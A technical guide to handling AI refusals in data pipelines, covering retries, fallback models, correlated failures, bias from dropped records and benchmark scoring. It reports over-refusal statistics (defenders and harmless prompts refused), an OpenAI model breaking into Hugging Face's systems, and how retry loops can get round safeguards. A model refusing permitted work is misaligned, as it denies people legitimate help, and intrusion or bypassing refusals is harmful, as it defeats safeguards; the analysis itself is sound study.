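| Is the refusal right? | The provider's rules and the policy area in the reply | Don't resend the record. Apply for access, or leave the record out and disclose it |
| Is the template at fault? | Whether the model also refuses neutral known records | Correct the template and rerun every affected record |
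| Can a permitted second model do the task? | That model's rules, the data contract and a test on similar records | Send the record there and store the model's name |
| Should a person decide? | What a missing or wrong answer would cost | Put the record in the review queue |

This order saves effort because answering either of the first two questions usually settles a whole group of records, while a reviewer settles them one at a time. It also removes restricted records before any automatic retry.

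An operator may send refused records to a second model only if its provider allows the work and the operator's contracts allow the data to go there. A hospital's permission to send patient reports to one company doesn't necessarily cover another. It is legitimate to choose a provider because its rules allow the work, but not to try one model after another until one processes prohibited work.

A retry loop can unintentionally defeat a safeguard by repeating or rewording a request until the model answers something it was right to refuse. When Larsen repeated harmful requests to a small Llama model, one judge model classed 83% of the responses as refusals, yet the Llama model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the requests. A program that resends every refused request until it gets an answer would keep the responses that were not refusals. Retry code should not resend requests in restricted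 policy areas, and elsewhere it should stop after a fixed number of attempts.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of refusing any given record on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of three refusals in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so two retries would recover nearly all refused records.

Now suppose the average is still 1%, but some records are far more likely to meet a refusal than others. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same record gives each record a refusal rate *q* drawn from Beta(0.01, 0.99). The chance of three refusals in a row is then

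average of *q*³ = (0.01 × 1.01 × 2.01) / (1 × 2 × 3) ≈ 0.0034

This is 0.34%, about 3,400 times the figure for independent attempts.

| Attempts made | Unanswered out of a million, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,384 | 10,000 |
| 4 | Practically none | 2,546 | 10,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a record that the model has refused once has about a 50% chance of being refused again, and after three refusals the chance is 75%. Each retry recovers a smaller share of the remaining records than the one before, because a growing proportion of them are records that the model nearly always refuses.

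Real correlations can be higher still. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six commercial models with 7,664 test prompts, then resent each refused prompt that was not classed as harmful to the same model four times. The share of resent prompts that got a mixture of answers and refusals ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0.5 would have produced a mixture for about 60%. The shares depended heavily on how Jordan treated responses that two judge models had labelled differently, but the most permissive rule gave at most 34.5%.

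Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable. But the prompts came from tests designed to provoke refusals, so an ordinary stream may contain more refusals due to chance.

These figures cover refusals the models wrote themselves. For classifier refusals, Anthropic warns that resending the request to the same model "usually earns another refusal". One retry is still reasonable in a pipeline where an earlier test, such as ten runs of the same 500 records, showed that the same record was often refused in some runs but not in others.

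After a server error, unlike after a refusal, the pipeline should resend the request to the same model, because an overloaded server usually recovers. It should pause before each retry and lengthen the pause each time. Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't help with these errors, because it responds only to classifier refusals and returns the first model's errors to the operator.

### Resending a batch

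Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't cover batch jobs, so the operator has to build a replacement:

1. Collect every request in the result file whose `stop_reason` is "refusal", along with any refusals that the model wrote as ordinary text.
2. Take out the records that the provider restricts, and any refused under "reasoning_extraction", which need a corrected template.
3. Send the rest to the second model with the same record identifiers, as a new batch or as single requests.
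4. Store one row per record, containing the original refusal, its policy area and the name of the model that finally answered.

Refusals written as text are easy to overlook because they don't trigger automatic fallback. In Jordan's screening, Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model declined another 790, so automatic fallback would have covered only about half of the refusals. No requests to the older Haiku 4.5 were blocked before it answered, but it declined 1,990 prompts in its own words. Some of the refusals were correct, since the set included harmful prompts, but the tests' makers had classed 517 of the 794 blocked prompts as harmless.

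If a single request uses streaming, in which the answer arrives piece by piece, two models may write one answer. When the filter interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the existing text. Without streaming, the fallback model starts again from the beginning, so a pipeline that needs each record to come from one model should turn streaming off. Anthropic also advises setting up fallback in every part of the code that sends requests, because error handlers and background jobs often build their own requests.

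Refused requests can cost money. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not charge for input if the filter blocked a request before the model wrote anything. Anthropic now charges for such refusals in some policy areas, including "reasoning_extraction", in order to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". If a field in the template caused "reasoning_extraction" refusals for a million requests of 1,000 tokens each, the operator would pay for a billion tokens and get no answers. Retrying each request twice would triple the bill. In every policy area, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written when the filter stops an answer partway. Refusals that cost nothing still count towards the request limit.

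Changing models also loses a discount. Anthropic can store a processed copy of a repeated template, which then costs a tenth of the normal input price to read. Storing the template for another model costs at least 1.25 times the normal price. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund of this extra cost for single requests, if the operator claims it within five minutes. Refusals in batches don't qualify. The loss should be small in most pipelines, because the first resent record stores the template for those that follow soon after.

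### When refusals exceed the fallback quota

How much fallback capacity an operator should reserve depends on the work. The average that Anthropic gave at Fable 5's launch would support reserving it for 5% of traffic. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on 2% of the tasks in its test of professional work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports refusals on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in another firm's tests.

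In the pipeline with two million records a day, a 5% quota lets the fallback model process about 4,200 records an hour, and normal refusals use about 170 of those. During a template-wide refusal, about 83,000 records an hour would need the fallback model, and about 79,000 of them would exceed the quota and get no answer. If those records still needed the fallback model after the fault ended, one hour's backlog would take almost 20 hours to clear at the spare quota of about 4,000 records an hour.

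Reserving capacity for all the traffic would mean paying for a second pipeline. It is cheaper to set a quota large enough for the largest sensitive stratum if all of it is blocked, and let the circuit breaker handle anything bigger. In this pipeline, a stratum that makes up 1% of the stream would add about 830 records an hour, so the quota could absorb four blocked strata of that size but not five. If the template is at fault, operators need to correct it and can hold the affected records until they do.

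### Does a second model fail independently?

If two models each refuse 1% of records and their refusals are independent, both refuse the same record in 0.01% of cases, or 100 in a million. Software engineers once relied on a similar calculation in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made them cheap to write.

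*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

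Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected versions from both universities, so the shared failures didn't come from one university's teaching. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested versions of a single small program, and that using more versions might still give the required reliability if engineers allow for shared failures when they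 calculate it.

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate will tend to fail on the same ones. Let *θ* be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. For two versions chosen independently,

chance that both fail = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The calculation for independent failures leaves out how much the chance of refusal varies between records. Suppose 1% of records each have an 80% chance of being refused by a randomly chosen model, and the rest each have a 0.2% chance. Each model then refuses about 1% of records overall, but two models both refuse about 0.64% (0.01 × 0.8² + 0.99 × 0.002²). That is 64 times the 0.01% expected if refusals were independent.

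Two models may also tend to refuse different records. The covariance between their refusal rates then replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be negative, and the second model then recovers more records than it would if the two models' refusals were independent.

Direct evidence on shared refusals is limited and mixed. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on about 1,100 harmless prompts written to look harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. These overlaps partly reflect high overall refusal rates. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all the prompts, which, combined with the two percentages, implies that Claude refused at least 43%. Claude's refusal rate on the prompts GPT-4.5 refused was therefore at most about one and a half times its overall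 rate.

Adiniaev and colleagues found the opposite in their study of 500 health questions. Fable 5's filter and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 25 of the same questions, fewer than the roughly 46 expected if their refusals had been independent. Gemini was therefore less likely to refuse a question that Fable 5 had rerouted than one that Fable 5 had answered. One difference between the studies is that Fable 5's refusals came from a filter aimed at biology, while Zhang and colleagues' prompts covered 44 sensitive topics.

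A fallback model from the same provider can work well because the provider has chosen to restrict it less. For example, Opus 5 can recover many records that Fable 5's biology filter stops. Opus 5's cybersecurity filter also triggers less often than Fable 5's, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model, which the nuclear industry has used for backup equipment. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each component's failures has a cause that disables every component. With a refusal rate *p* for each model,

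chance that both refuse = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

| Share of refusals with a common cause | Both models refuse, out of a million records |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 10% | 1,081 |
| 50% | 5,025 |

These figures use *p* = 1%. At *β* = 10%, adding a third model would reduce the 1,081 only to about 1,001, because the common cause stops all three models. That cause might be a phrase in the template or a fault at a cloud company that hosts every model. Changing the template or the host might therefore recover more records than adding a third model.

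Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems. But refusals are common enough for the operator to measure how often both models refuse the same record, and sending the second model only records that the first has refused makes this efficient. Suppose the second model refuses 15 out of 300, or 5%. If the first model refuses 0.2% of a stream, the pair would leave 0.01% of records unanswered, which is 200 records a day in the example pipeline, with a 95% interval of about 110 to 325. The operator should repeat the measurement for each sensitive stratum and after each filter change.

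### What a change of model does to the data

An answer from the second model is useful only if it means the same as an answer from the first. On one programming test, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% with fallback models and 79.03% if every task that used one counts as a failure. Fallback models took part in 23 of the 267 tasks. The two scores imply that 16 of those 23 tasks succeeded (70%), compared with 86% of the others. The filter didn't choose the 23 tasks at random, so the difference may be due to the tasks as much as the models.

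The operator can separate the two by sending the second model records that the first has answered. In the earlier stratified test, the first model answered 510 of 600 overdose reports with the Västmanland template. Suppose the template also includes a question about whether the patient was seriously harmed, and the second model answers all 510.

| | Second model: serious harm | Second model: no serious harm |
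|---|---|---|
| First model: serious harm | 120 | 9 |
| First model: no serious harm | 36 | 345 |

The models agree on 91% of the reports, but the first finds serious harm in 129 (25%) and the second in 156 (31%). McNemar's test gives (36 − 9)² / 45 = 16.2, far above the threshold of 3.84, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If only the 15% of overdose reports that the first model refuses went to the second, this difference would raise the measured share of serious harm by about 0.8 percentage points. If the refusal rate then rose to 50%, the increase would be 2.6 points, which an analyst might mistake for a real change in patient safety.

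A pharmacist should read the 45 reports on which the models disagree, plus a sample of those on which they agree, because models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, so two strong models may agree on a wrong label.

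Voting among many models doesn't remove this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

The comparison on shared records also leaves out every record that the first model refused, and the second model may do worse on those. A pharmacist can check 50 of the second model's answers to refused reports. If all 50 are right, the model's error rate on such reports is probably below 6%.

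If the models differ too much, the operator can send the whole stratum to the second model, including reports that the first has answered. The same model then labels every overdose report, so changes over time within the stratum remain meaningful, but comparisons between overdoses and other reports become less reliable. Running every stratum through the second model solves that problem too, but requires processing every report again.

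### The queue of held records

People review the remaining records. Suppose two models leave 200 records a day unanswered and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. One reviewer can process 240 in an eight-hour day, which is just enough. If the true number is 325, the upper end of the interval, the queue grows by 85 records a day.

The operator should limit the queue to what reviewers can clear in time:

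maximum queue = records reviewed per day × longest acceptable wait in days

With 240 reviews a day and a five-day limit, the queue can hold 1,200 records. If it grew by 85 records a day, it would fill in about two weeks. No stratum should take more than about a quarter of the queue, or one blocked topic could crowd out all the others. When a stratum reaches its share, the pipeline should pause it and alert the operator, because dropping the extra records would create an unplanned gap.

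A template-wide refusal should add one entry to this queue, with a link to the affected records in separate storage. Reviewing 79,000 records individually doesn't help when their shared template needs correcting. After the correction, the pipeline should release the records gradually, starting with about 1,000, so that a failed correction doesn't cause all the same refusals again.

The oldest record isn't always the best one to read first. A sensible order is:

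1. A few records from every new combination of template, stratum and policy area, because reading ten may reveal a fault that affects thousands.
2. Records where a delay could harm somebody, such as a report of a dosing error that a clinic may be about to repeat.
3. All the others in random order.

The random order is useful if the reviewers fall behind, because the records they have read are still a fair sample of the third group. If they read the oldest first, the operator would know nothing about the latest refusals.

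Reviewers should do the same task that the template set for the model, using the same labels. If their labels will be used to check the second model's answer, they should not see that answer. They also need an option for records that don't contain enough information. Refused records are likely to include many accounts of injury, abuse and self-harm, so several people should take turns reviewing them.

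Some records will reach the time limit without an answer, and privacy rules require deleting others before then. The pipeline should enter each of these records in the downstream table as "no answer", with the reason and the stratum, and never as "No".

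## Reporting results when the refused records are missing

Many analysts drop the records marked "no answer" in the downstream table and calculate percentages from the rest. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models edited human-written texts, and the researchers removed every text that a model refused to edit, "to avoid biasing our results". This keeps refusal messages out of the data, but the results then contain little information about the offensive texts that triggered the refusals.

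Dropping refused records is harmless only if they resemble the answered ones. They rarely do, because refusal depends mostly on content, and content is usually what the pipeline measures. For example, if a pipeline counts violent incidents, the model is most likely to refuse the reports that describe violence.

### The range that the answers allow

Suppose a pipeline labels 100,000 incident reports as violent or not violent. The model refuses 3,000 of them (3%) and labels 7,760 of the other 97,000 as violent (8%). The true share of violent reports is

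true share = share answered × violent share among the answered + share refused × violent share among the refused

Only the last quantity is unknown, and it must lie between 0% and 100%. The true share is therefore at least 0.97 × 8% + 0.03 × 0% = 7.76% and at most 0.97 × 8% + 0.03 × 100% = 10.76%. The range is always as wide as the share of missing records. If all 3,000 refused reports are violent, there would be 10,760 violent reports and the table would omit 28% of them, although the refusal rate is only 3%.

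Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains why collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. A million reports with the same refusal rate would have the same three-point range. An ordinary margin of error for the 8% would be about 0.2 percentage points, but it measures only sampling error, not the uncertainty caused by refusals.

An analyst who publishes 8% as the true share has to assume that the records are missing at random, meaning that violent reports were no more likely to be missing than others. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Critics of his approach object that the ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar method in 1954 but played it down in 1977 for that reason. Many readers could still use the range at a refusal rate of 3%, but probably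 not at 40%.

Every number in a table needs its own range. Suppose 20,000 of the reports come from emergency departments, and the model refuses 2,400 of them and labels 4,400 as violent. The violent share of emergency department reports is then between 22% and 34%. For the other 80,000 reports, with 600 refusals and 3,360 violent labels, it is between 4.2% and 4.95%.

### Reading some of the refused records

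A pipeline's operator still has the full text of every refused record, whereas people who ignore a survey may never answer it. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the 3,000 refused reports, chosen at random, and finds that 180 (60%) are violent. The estimate for all reports becomes 0.97 × 8% + 0.03 × 60% = 9.56%. The 60% has a 95% margin of error of 5.5 points, which shrinks to 0.17 points when multiplied by the 3% refusal rate. The range is now 9.39% to 9.73%, about a ninth as wide as before. Reading the 300 reports takes ten hours at two minutes each. Reading only 50 would narrow the range to a width of about 0.8 points.

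By this estimate, the table omits 1,800 of 9,560 violent reports, or 19%, which could easily create a false trend. If the model had answered every report in the previous year and the true share of violent reports had not changed, the table would show that share falling from 9.56% to 8.00% entirely because of refusals.

Reviewers may disagree about some reports, such as a threat without physical contact. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes calculating the result for every defensible way of labelling such texts. If 15 of the 180 violent reports and 15 of the 120 others are ambiguous, the violent share is between 55% and 65% among refused reports and between 9.41% and 9.71% overall, ignoring sampling error. Answered reports can be ambiguous too, and this may matter more because there are 32 times as many of them.

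### What goes missing in different fields

In security, every request that Campbell and colleagues studied came from an authorised defence competition, so every refusal denied help to a legitimate user. Of the three models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Across the three, the refusal rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% for responding to incidents and zero for analysing logs. Anyone who used the answers to count what the defenders had worked on would have missed almost half of the requests about making systems harder to attack and none of those about analysing logs.

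Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" had a refusal rate of 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for the others. Among the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, the refusal rate was 32.7%, compared with 12.3% among the ten closest to an answered one. Some of the difference between tasks may be measurement error, because answers about malware probably contain more of the warnings that the team's phrase list counted as refusals.

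*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, describes a more recent case. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its main cloud model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco recommends that security teams monitor refusal rates. One incident can't provide such a rate, but it shows that a model may refuse to process evidence that an investigation needs.

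Personal data can trigger refusals too. In *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on turning ordinary questions into SQL, the language of database queries. They used 319 databases based on public health datasets and added columns such as email addresses. With a system prompt that stressed safety, Llama 2 refused up to 97% of questions. It also refused 58% of questions that involved no personal data, apparently because of the column names, which would be part of the template in a pipeline.

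Newer models refused fewer questions. The highest refusal rates were 18% for Llama 3 and 9% for Llama 3.1, while Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini stayed below 1%. The team counted a question as refused if any of five attempts was refused, so Llama 3.1's rate for a single attempt could be from 1.8% to 9%.

*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* describes a test of GPT-4 on 200 emergency department notes. Azure's filter blocked three notes (1.5%), which the researchers omitted. The filter covers violence and self-harm, which may be more common in the notes of people who have been in prison, but three notes are too few to show a pattern.

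Retrying can make the remaining missing records less random. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from patients' records. In 11 cases, a filter intermittently blocked the response, and retries usually worked. In another eight, the model itself refused, and those refusals persisted. All eight involved sensitive clinical content, so the records still missing after the retries were mostly sensitive ones.

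Refusals can remove the posts that hate-speech research most needs. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* found that refused posts were generally more toxic than average. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the full data, posts about religion 1.49 times, and posts about gender 0.81 times. If 10% of all posts concerned nationality and a model refused 20% of the total, then at the nationality ratio above, these posts would make up 16.3% of the refusals and only 8.4% of the answers. The study also counted answers with added moralising as refusals, so not all of the refused posts would be missing from a real table.

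Dropping refusals can also hide unequal treatment. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on situations such as renting a room to a person with a mental illness, where the person was described as either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

The team then tried seven automatic methods for measuring bias. None identified this difference, even when the team put the refusals back. Most of the methods that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated a polite refusal as unbiased. With one word list, adding the refusals lowered the measured bias against North Koreans from 2.16 to 1.95 times the American level. The score from another list rose, but only because that list contained "can", which the program found in "I can't".

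Gaps in legal records can depend on language. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested models on Swiss criminal rulings and found that refusal rates for summaries ranged from 0% for Qwen3 to 14.7% for GPT-OSS. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of translations into German, so a French collection would have about seven times as many gaps. The test passages were the most severe from more than 15,000 documents, most of which contain nothing sensitive, so the refusal rate in ordinary work would be much lower.

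Some results remain reliable even when many records are missing. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested refused 44% of requests about interviews with gunshot survivors, but the best set-ups still found all 11 main themes that human readers had identified. A theme needs to appear only once to be listed, whereas a count of how many men mentioned it would be much less reliable.

### Three ways to score Claude Fable 5

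Independent tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much a result can depend on how refusals are treated. In June 2026, Fable 5's filter stopped 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Artificial Analysis had the older Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions instead. The combined score was 53%, the highest of any model at the time and more than 7 points above Opus 4.8's own score.

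Fable 5's own correct answers make up between 44% and 53% of the exam, depending on how many of the 9% Opus 4.8 got right. Opus 4.8 alone scored just under 46%, so Fable 5 could have ranked below it if refusals had counted as failures. This would have required Opus 4.8 to get most of the refused questions right. If it did no better on them than on the rest, Fable 5 would have scored about 49% and stayed in first place.

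The table compares three scoring rules. The ranges, and the figure of 41.8%, follow from the published scores.

| Test | Another model answers | Refusals count as failures | Refused items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 | 53% | 44% to 53% | 48% to 58% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89% to 100% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 came second on Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the firm's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader of the overall score would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

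SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI reports that fallback models took part in 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks. The two published scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, while 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback were solved.

The fallback score predicts results for a customer who uses the same fallback, and the failure score predicts results for a customer without one. A score that leaves out the refused items measures how well the model does on the items that pass its filter. This last score is comparable with another model's only if both are scored on the same items. Agents' Last Exam compared three models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%.

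Even a fair comparison, limited to questions both models answered, can make the model that refused look better than it is. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* compared chatbots on questions from a clinic's telephone line. After the researchers removed the questions that the Azure chatbot could not answer, another chatbot, Alice, led by only 83.9% to 79.2%, a much smaller gap than before. Alice had scored 85.2% on the full set, so it had done better than its average on the removed questions.

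A few refusals can decide a close ranking. In *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), a test by the AI company Caura.ai, Fable 5 returned blank answers to six of 200 questions, the same 3% rate as in the incident-report example. Other models scored the blanks at about 1 out of 10. Fable 5 came third with an average of 8.35, behind Opus 4.8 with 8.48. Without the blanks, its average would have been about 8.58.

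When most items are missing, no scoring rule can make up for them. LatchBio's *When It Answers, Fable 5.1 Is Strong* reports that the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one biology test. Across LatchBio's tests, it never refused work on model organisms such as mice or zebrafish, but did refuse some analyses of the human genome. The seven answers therefore can't be used to estimate how the model would do on the other 93 tasks.

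*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles hidden in invented documents. Filters blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 attempts that got an answer, the model recovered at least 91% of the hidden facts. Its score over all 600 was 2.3%, which Eisner describes as a lower bound, and the upper bound is almost 100%.

These tests cover the filters in use from June to September 2026. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so a score is informative only if its date is given.

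### What each remedy assumes

Weighting is a common remedy for missing data. In the incident-report example, the analyst takes the violent share of answered reports from emergency departments (25%) and from other sources (4.2%), and weights each by that source's share of all reports received. This gives 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 4.2%, or about 8.4%. The reviewer's sample gave 9.56%, so the correction is too small. Weighting accounts for the higher refusal rate in emergency departments, but it assumes that refused reports are no more likely to be violent than answered ones from the same source, which is false if the filter reacts to violence.

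A second model can label all 3,000 refused reports. If it labels 63% of them violent, the overall share is 9.65%. That figure is right only if the second model's mistakes cancel out, and agreement among several models wouldn't prove that they do. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), the labels of several models can't determine the true share without further assumptions, such as independent errors. The analyst also needs error rates checked against outside evidence, and the operator should measure those rates on refused records.

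Combining the second model with the reviewer's sample works better than using either alone. Suppose the model wrongly calls 18 of the 300 sampled reports violent and misses nine violent ones. It overcounts by nine in 300, or 3 points, so the corrected share is 63% − 3% = 60%. The margin of error falls from 5.5 to 3.4 points because the sample is now used to estimate only the model's net error. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) applies a related idea where customers' ratings are missing but their chat transcripts are available. It uses a model's readings of the transcripts to narrow the bounds, and allows those readings to be anything from pure noise to perfect predictions.

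| Method | What it assumes about the refused reports | Estimated share of violent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping them | They are violent as often as the answered ones | 8.00% |
| Bounds | Nothing | 7.76% to 10.76% |
| Weighting by source | Within each source, they are violent as often as the answered ones | 8.4% |
| Second model | Its mistakes on them cancel out | 9.65% |
| 300 hand labels | The sample is random and the reviewer is right | 9.39% to 9.73% |
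| Second model corrected by 300 hand labels | The sample is random and the reviewer is right | 9.46% to 9.66% |

All six methods also assume that the first model labelled the 97,000 answered reports correctly. If it missed one violent report in ten, every estimate in the table would be too low, and even the bounds might not contain the true share.

### What a report has to disclose

A note under the table could read:

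> The pipeline received 100,000 reports. The model refused 3,000 (3%), including 2,400 of the 20,000 from emergency departments, and labelled 7,760 of the rest as violent. A reviewer read a random sample of 300 refused reports and found 180 violent. We estimate that 9.6% of all reports are violent (95% interval 9.4% to 9.7%). Without the reviewer's sample, the share could be anywhere from 7.8% to 10.8%.

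Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate, calculated before any refusals are removed. They also suggest a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. In a pipeline, the groups should include every stratum compared in the table and every period in which the model or filter changed. Records lost to server errors or time limits need their own count because these losses are probably less related to content. The note should also say which refusals the provider intended, since readers can't expect those gaps to close.

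The method for detecting refusals also belongs in the report. The first program Kashif and colleagues used searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe. It missed 20 refusals of North Korean requests because those refusals used a curly one, so the measured ratio between the two groups on that dataset was 1.15 instead of 1.76.

If a fallback model supplied some of the answers, the results table should include its name and the number of answers it supplied. Artificial Analysis' current rankings page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, includes "Opus 4.8 Fallback" in Fable 5's label. Fable 5 leads Opus 5 there by 55.5% to 54.9%. That lead is far smaller than the share of questions that went to the fallback model at launch (9%), so readers need the label to interpret the ranking. Eisner's results table has a column for the number of items each model answered, which takes little space and makes it easy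 to spot a score based on 14 of 600 items.

Sometimes nobody can read the refused records, for example because privacy rules required their deletion. The operator can then publish only the bounds or an estimate that depends on an untested assumption. For emergency departments in the example, the bounds are 22% and 34%. If a decision depends on whether the share is above 30%, the operator should state in the note that the table can't be used to determine this.

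## What can be guaranteed, and by whom

A note under a table describes a finished run, but the table's users usually also want a promise about the next one. An operator might promise to account for every record, to get answers for a stated share of them, or to deliver correct answers. Each promise needs its own evidence, so a contract for "99.5% reliability" means little unless it specifies which promise it covers.

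### Three promises

The operator can enforce complete accounting, because it depends on the pipeline's own code and not on the model. Before releasing a table, a program checks that

records received = answers + fallback answers + refusals + errors + records still waiting

and that every identifier appears exactly once. Comparing totals alone isn't enough, since one lost record and one duplicate would cancel out. If the check fails, the program holds the table back. The number of records received should come from the source system, which in Västmanland would be the count of reports that staff filed that day. Otherwise, a report that disappeared on its way into the pipeline would be missing from both sides of the equation.

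A pipeline could keep this promise even if the model refused every record. The share of records that will get answers has to be estimated statistically, and any estimate holds only for the same template, model, filter and mix of records. In the earlier stratified test, the Västmanland template had a refusal rate of 0.23%, with an upper limit of about 0.7%. Under those conditions, the operator could promise answers for 99% of reports but not for 99.5%.

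Accuracy needs a separate test against known answers. In one such test, o4-mini agreed with two pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports, which gives a 95% interval of about 92% to 98% for its agreement rate. That result doesn't cover reports labeled by a fallback model or a reviewer, which need their own tests. A promise about accuracy can also conflict with a promise about the share of reports answered, because an output format without a way to refuse raises the share answered but can lower accuracy. An operator whose contract rewards only the share answered has a reason to choose such a format.

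### What the providers promise

What an operator can promise depends partly on what its provider promises. Google Cloud promises 99.5% monthly uptime, or 95% for some models, in its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026. Only errors with HTTP codes of 500 or above count against uptime, and only while they exceed 5% of valid requests for at least five consecutive minutes. Requests that Google blocks return code 200, so they don't count. Even if they returned code 500, a block on a stratum that made up 1% of the traffic would stay below the 5% threshold.

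Google's agreement might not compensate customers for a failure of the filter itself. The faulty filter configuration of 27 February 2026 caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to the copy of Google's incident report published by Pingoru (2026). Under the current agreement, a customer whose requests all failed during that time would have had 99.71% uptime for the month and received no compensation.

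Microsoft (2025) calculates uptime for its Azure models by averaging the error rate over every minute of a 30-day period, and counts minutes without requests as error-free. This disadvantages small nightly jobs. If Västmanland sent its 36 reports within one minute each night and every request failed for 30 nights, its uptime would still be 99.93%, too high to qualify for a credit.

It is partly unclear whether a refusal counts as a failure on Azure. Microsoft defines an error code as a sign of failure "such as an HTTP status code in the 5xx range", but its filter returns code 400 for a blocked request. For Purview, a data-management service in the same document, Microsoft expressly excludes codes from 400 to 499. Its definition for AI models has no such exclusion, so a customer could argue that blocked requests count. Microsoft could reply that the fault was in the request, not the service.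 Blocked answers don't count because they return code 200.

OpenAI's promises mostly cover customers who pay for speed or reserved capacity. Its *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers large companies 99.9% uptime on models up to GPT-5.5. For newer models, OpenAI sells reserved capacity, but its *Reserved Tier for API Customers* excludes batch jobs. Its *Fast mode FAQ* advises against running large data jobs on the faster service. Whether a refusal reduces uptime depends on how the contract defines uptime, so a buyer should get that definition in writing.

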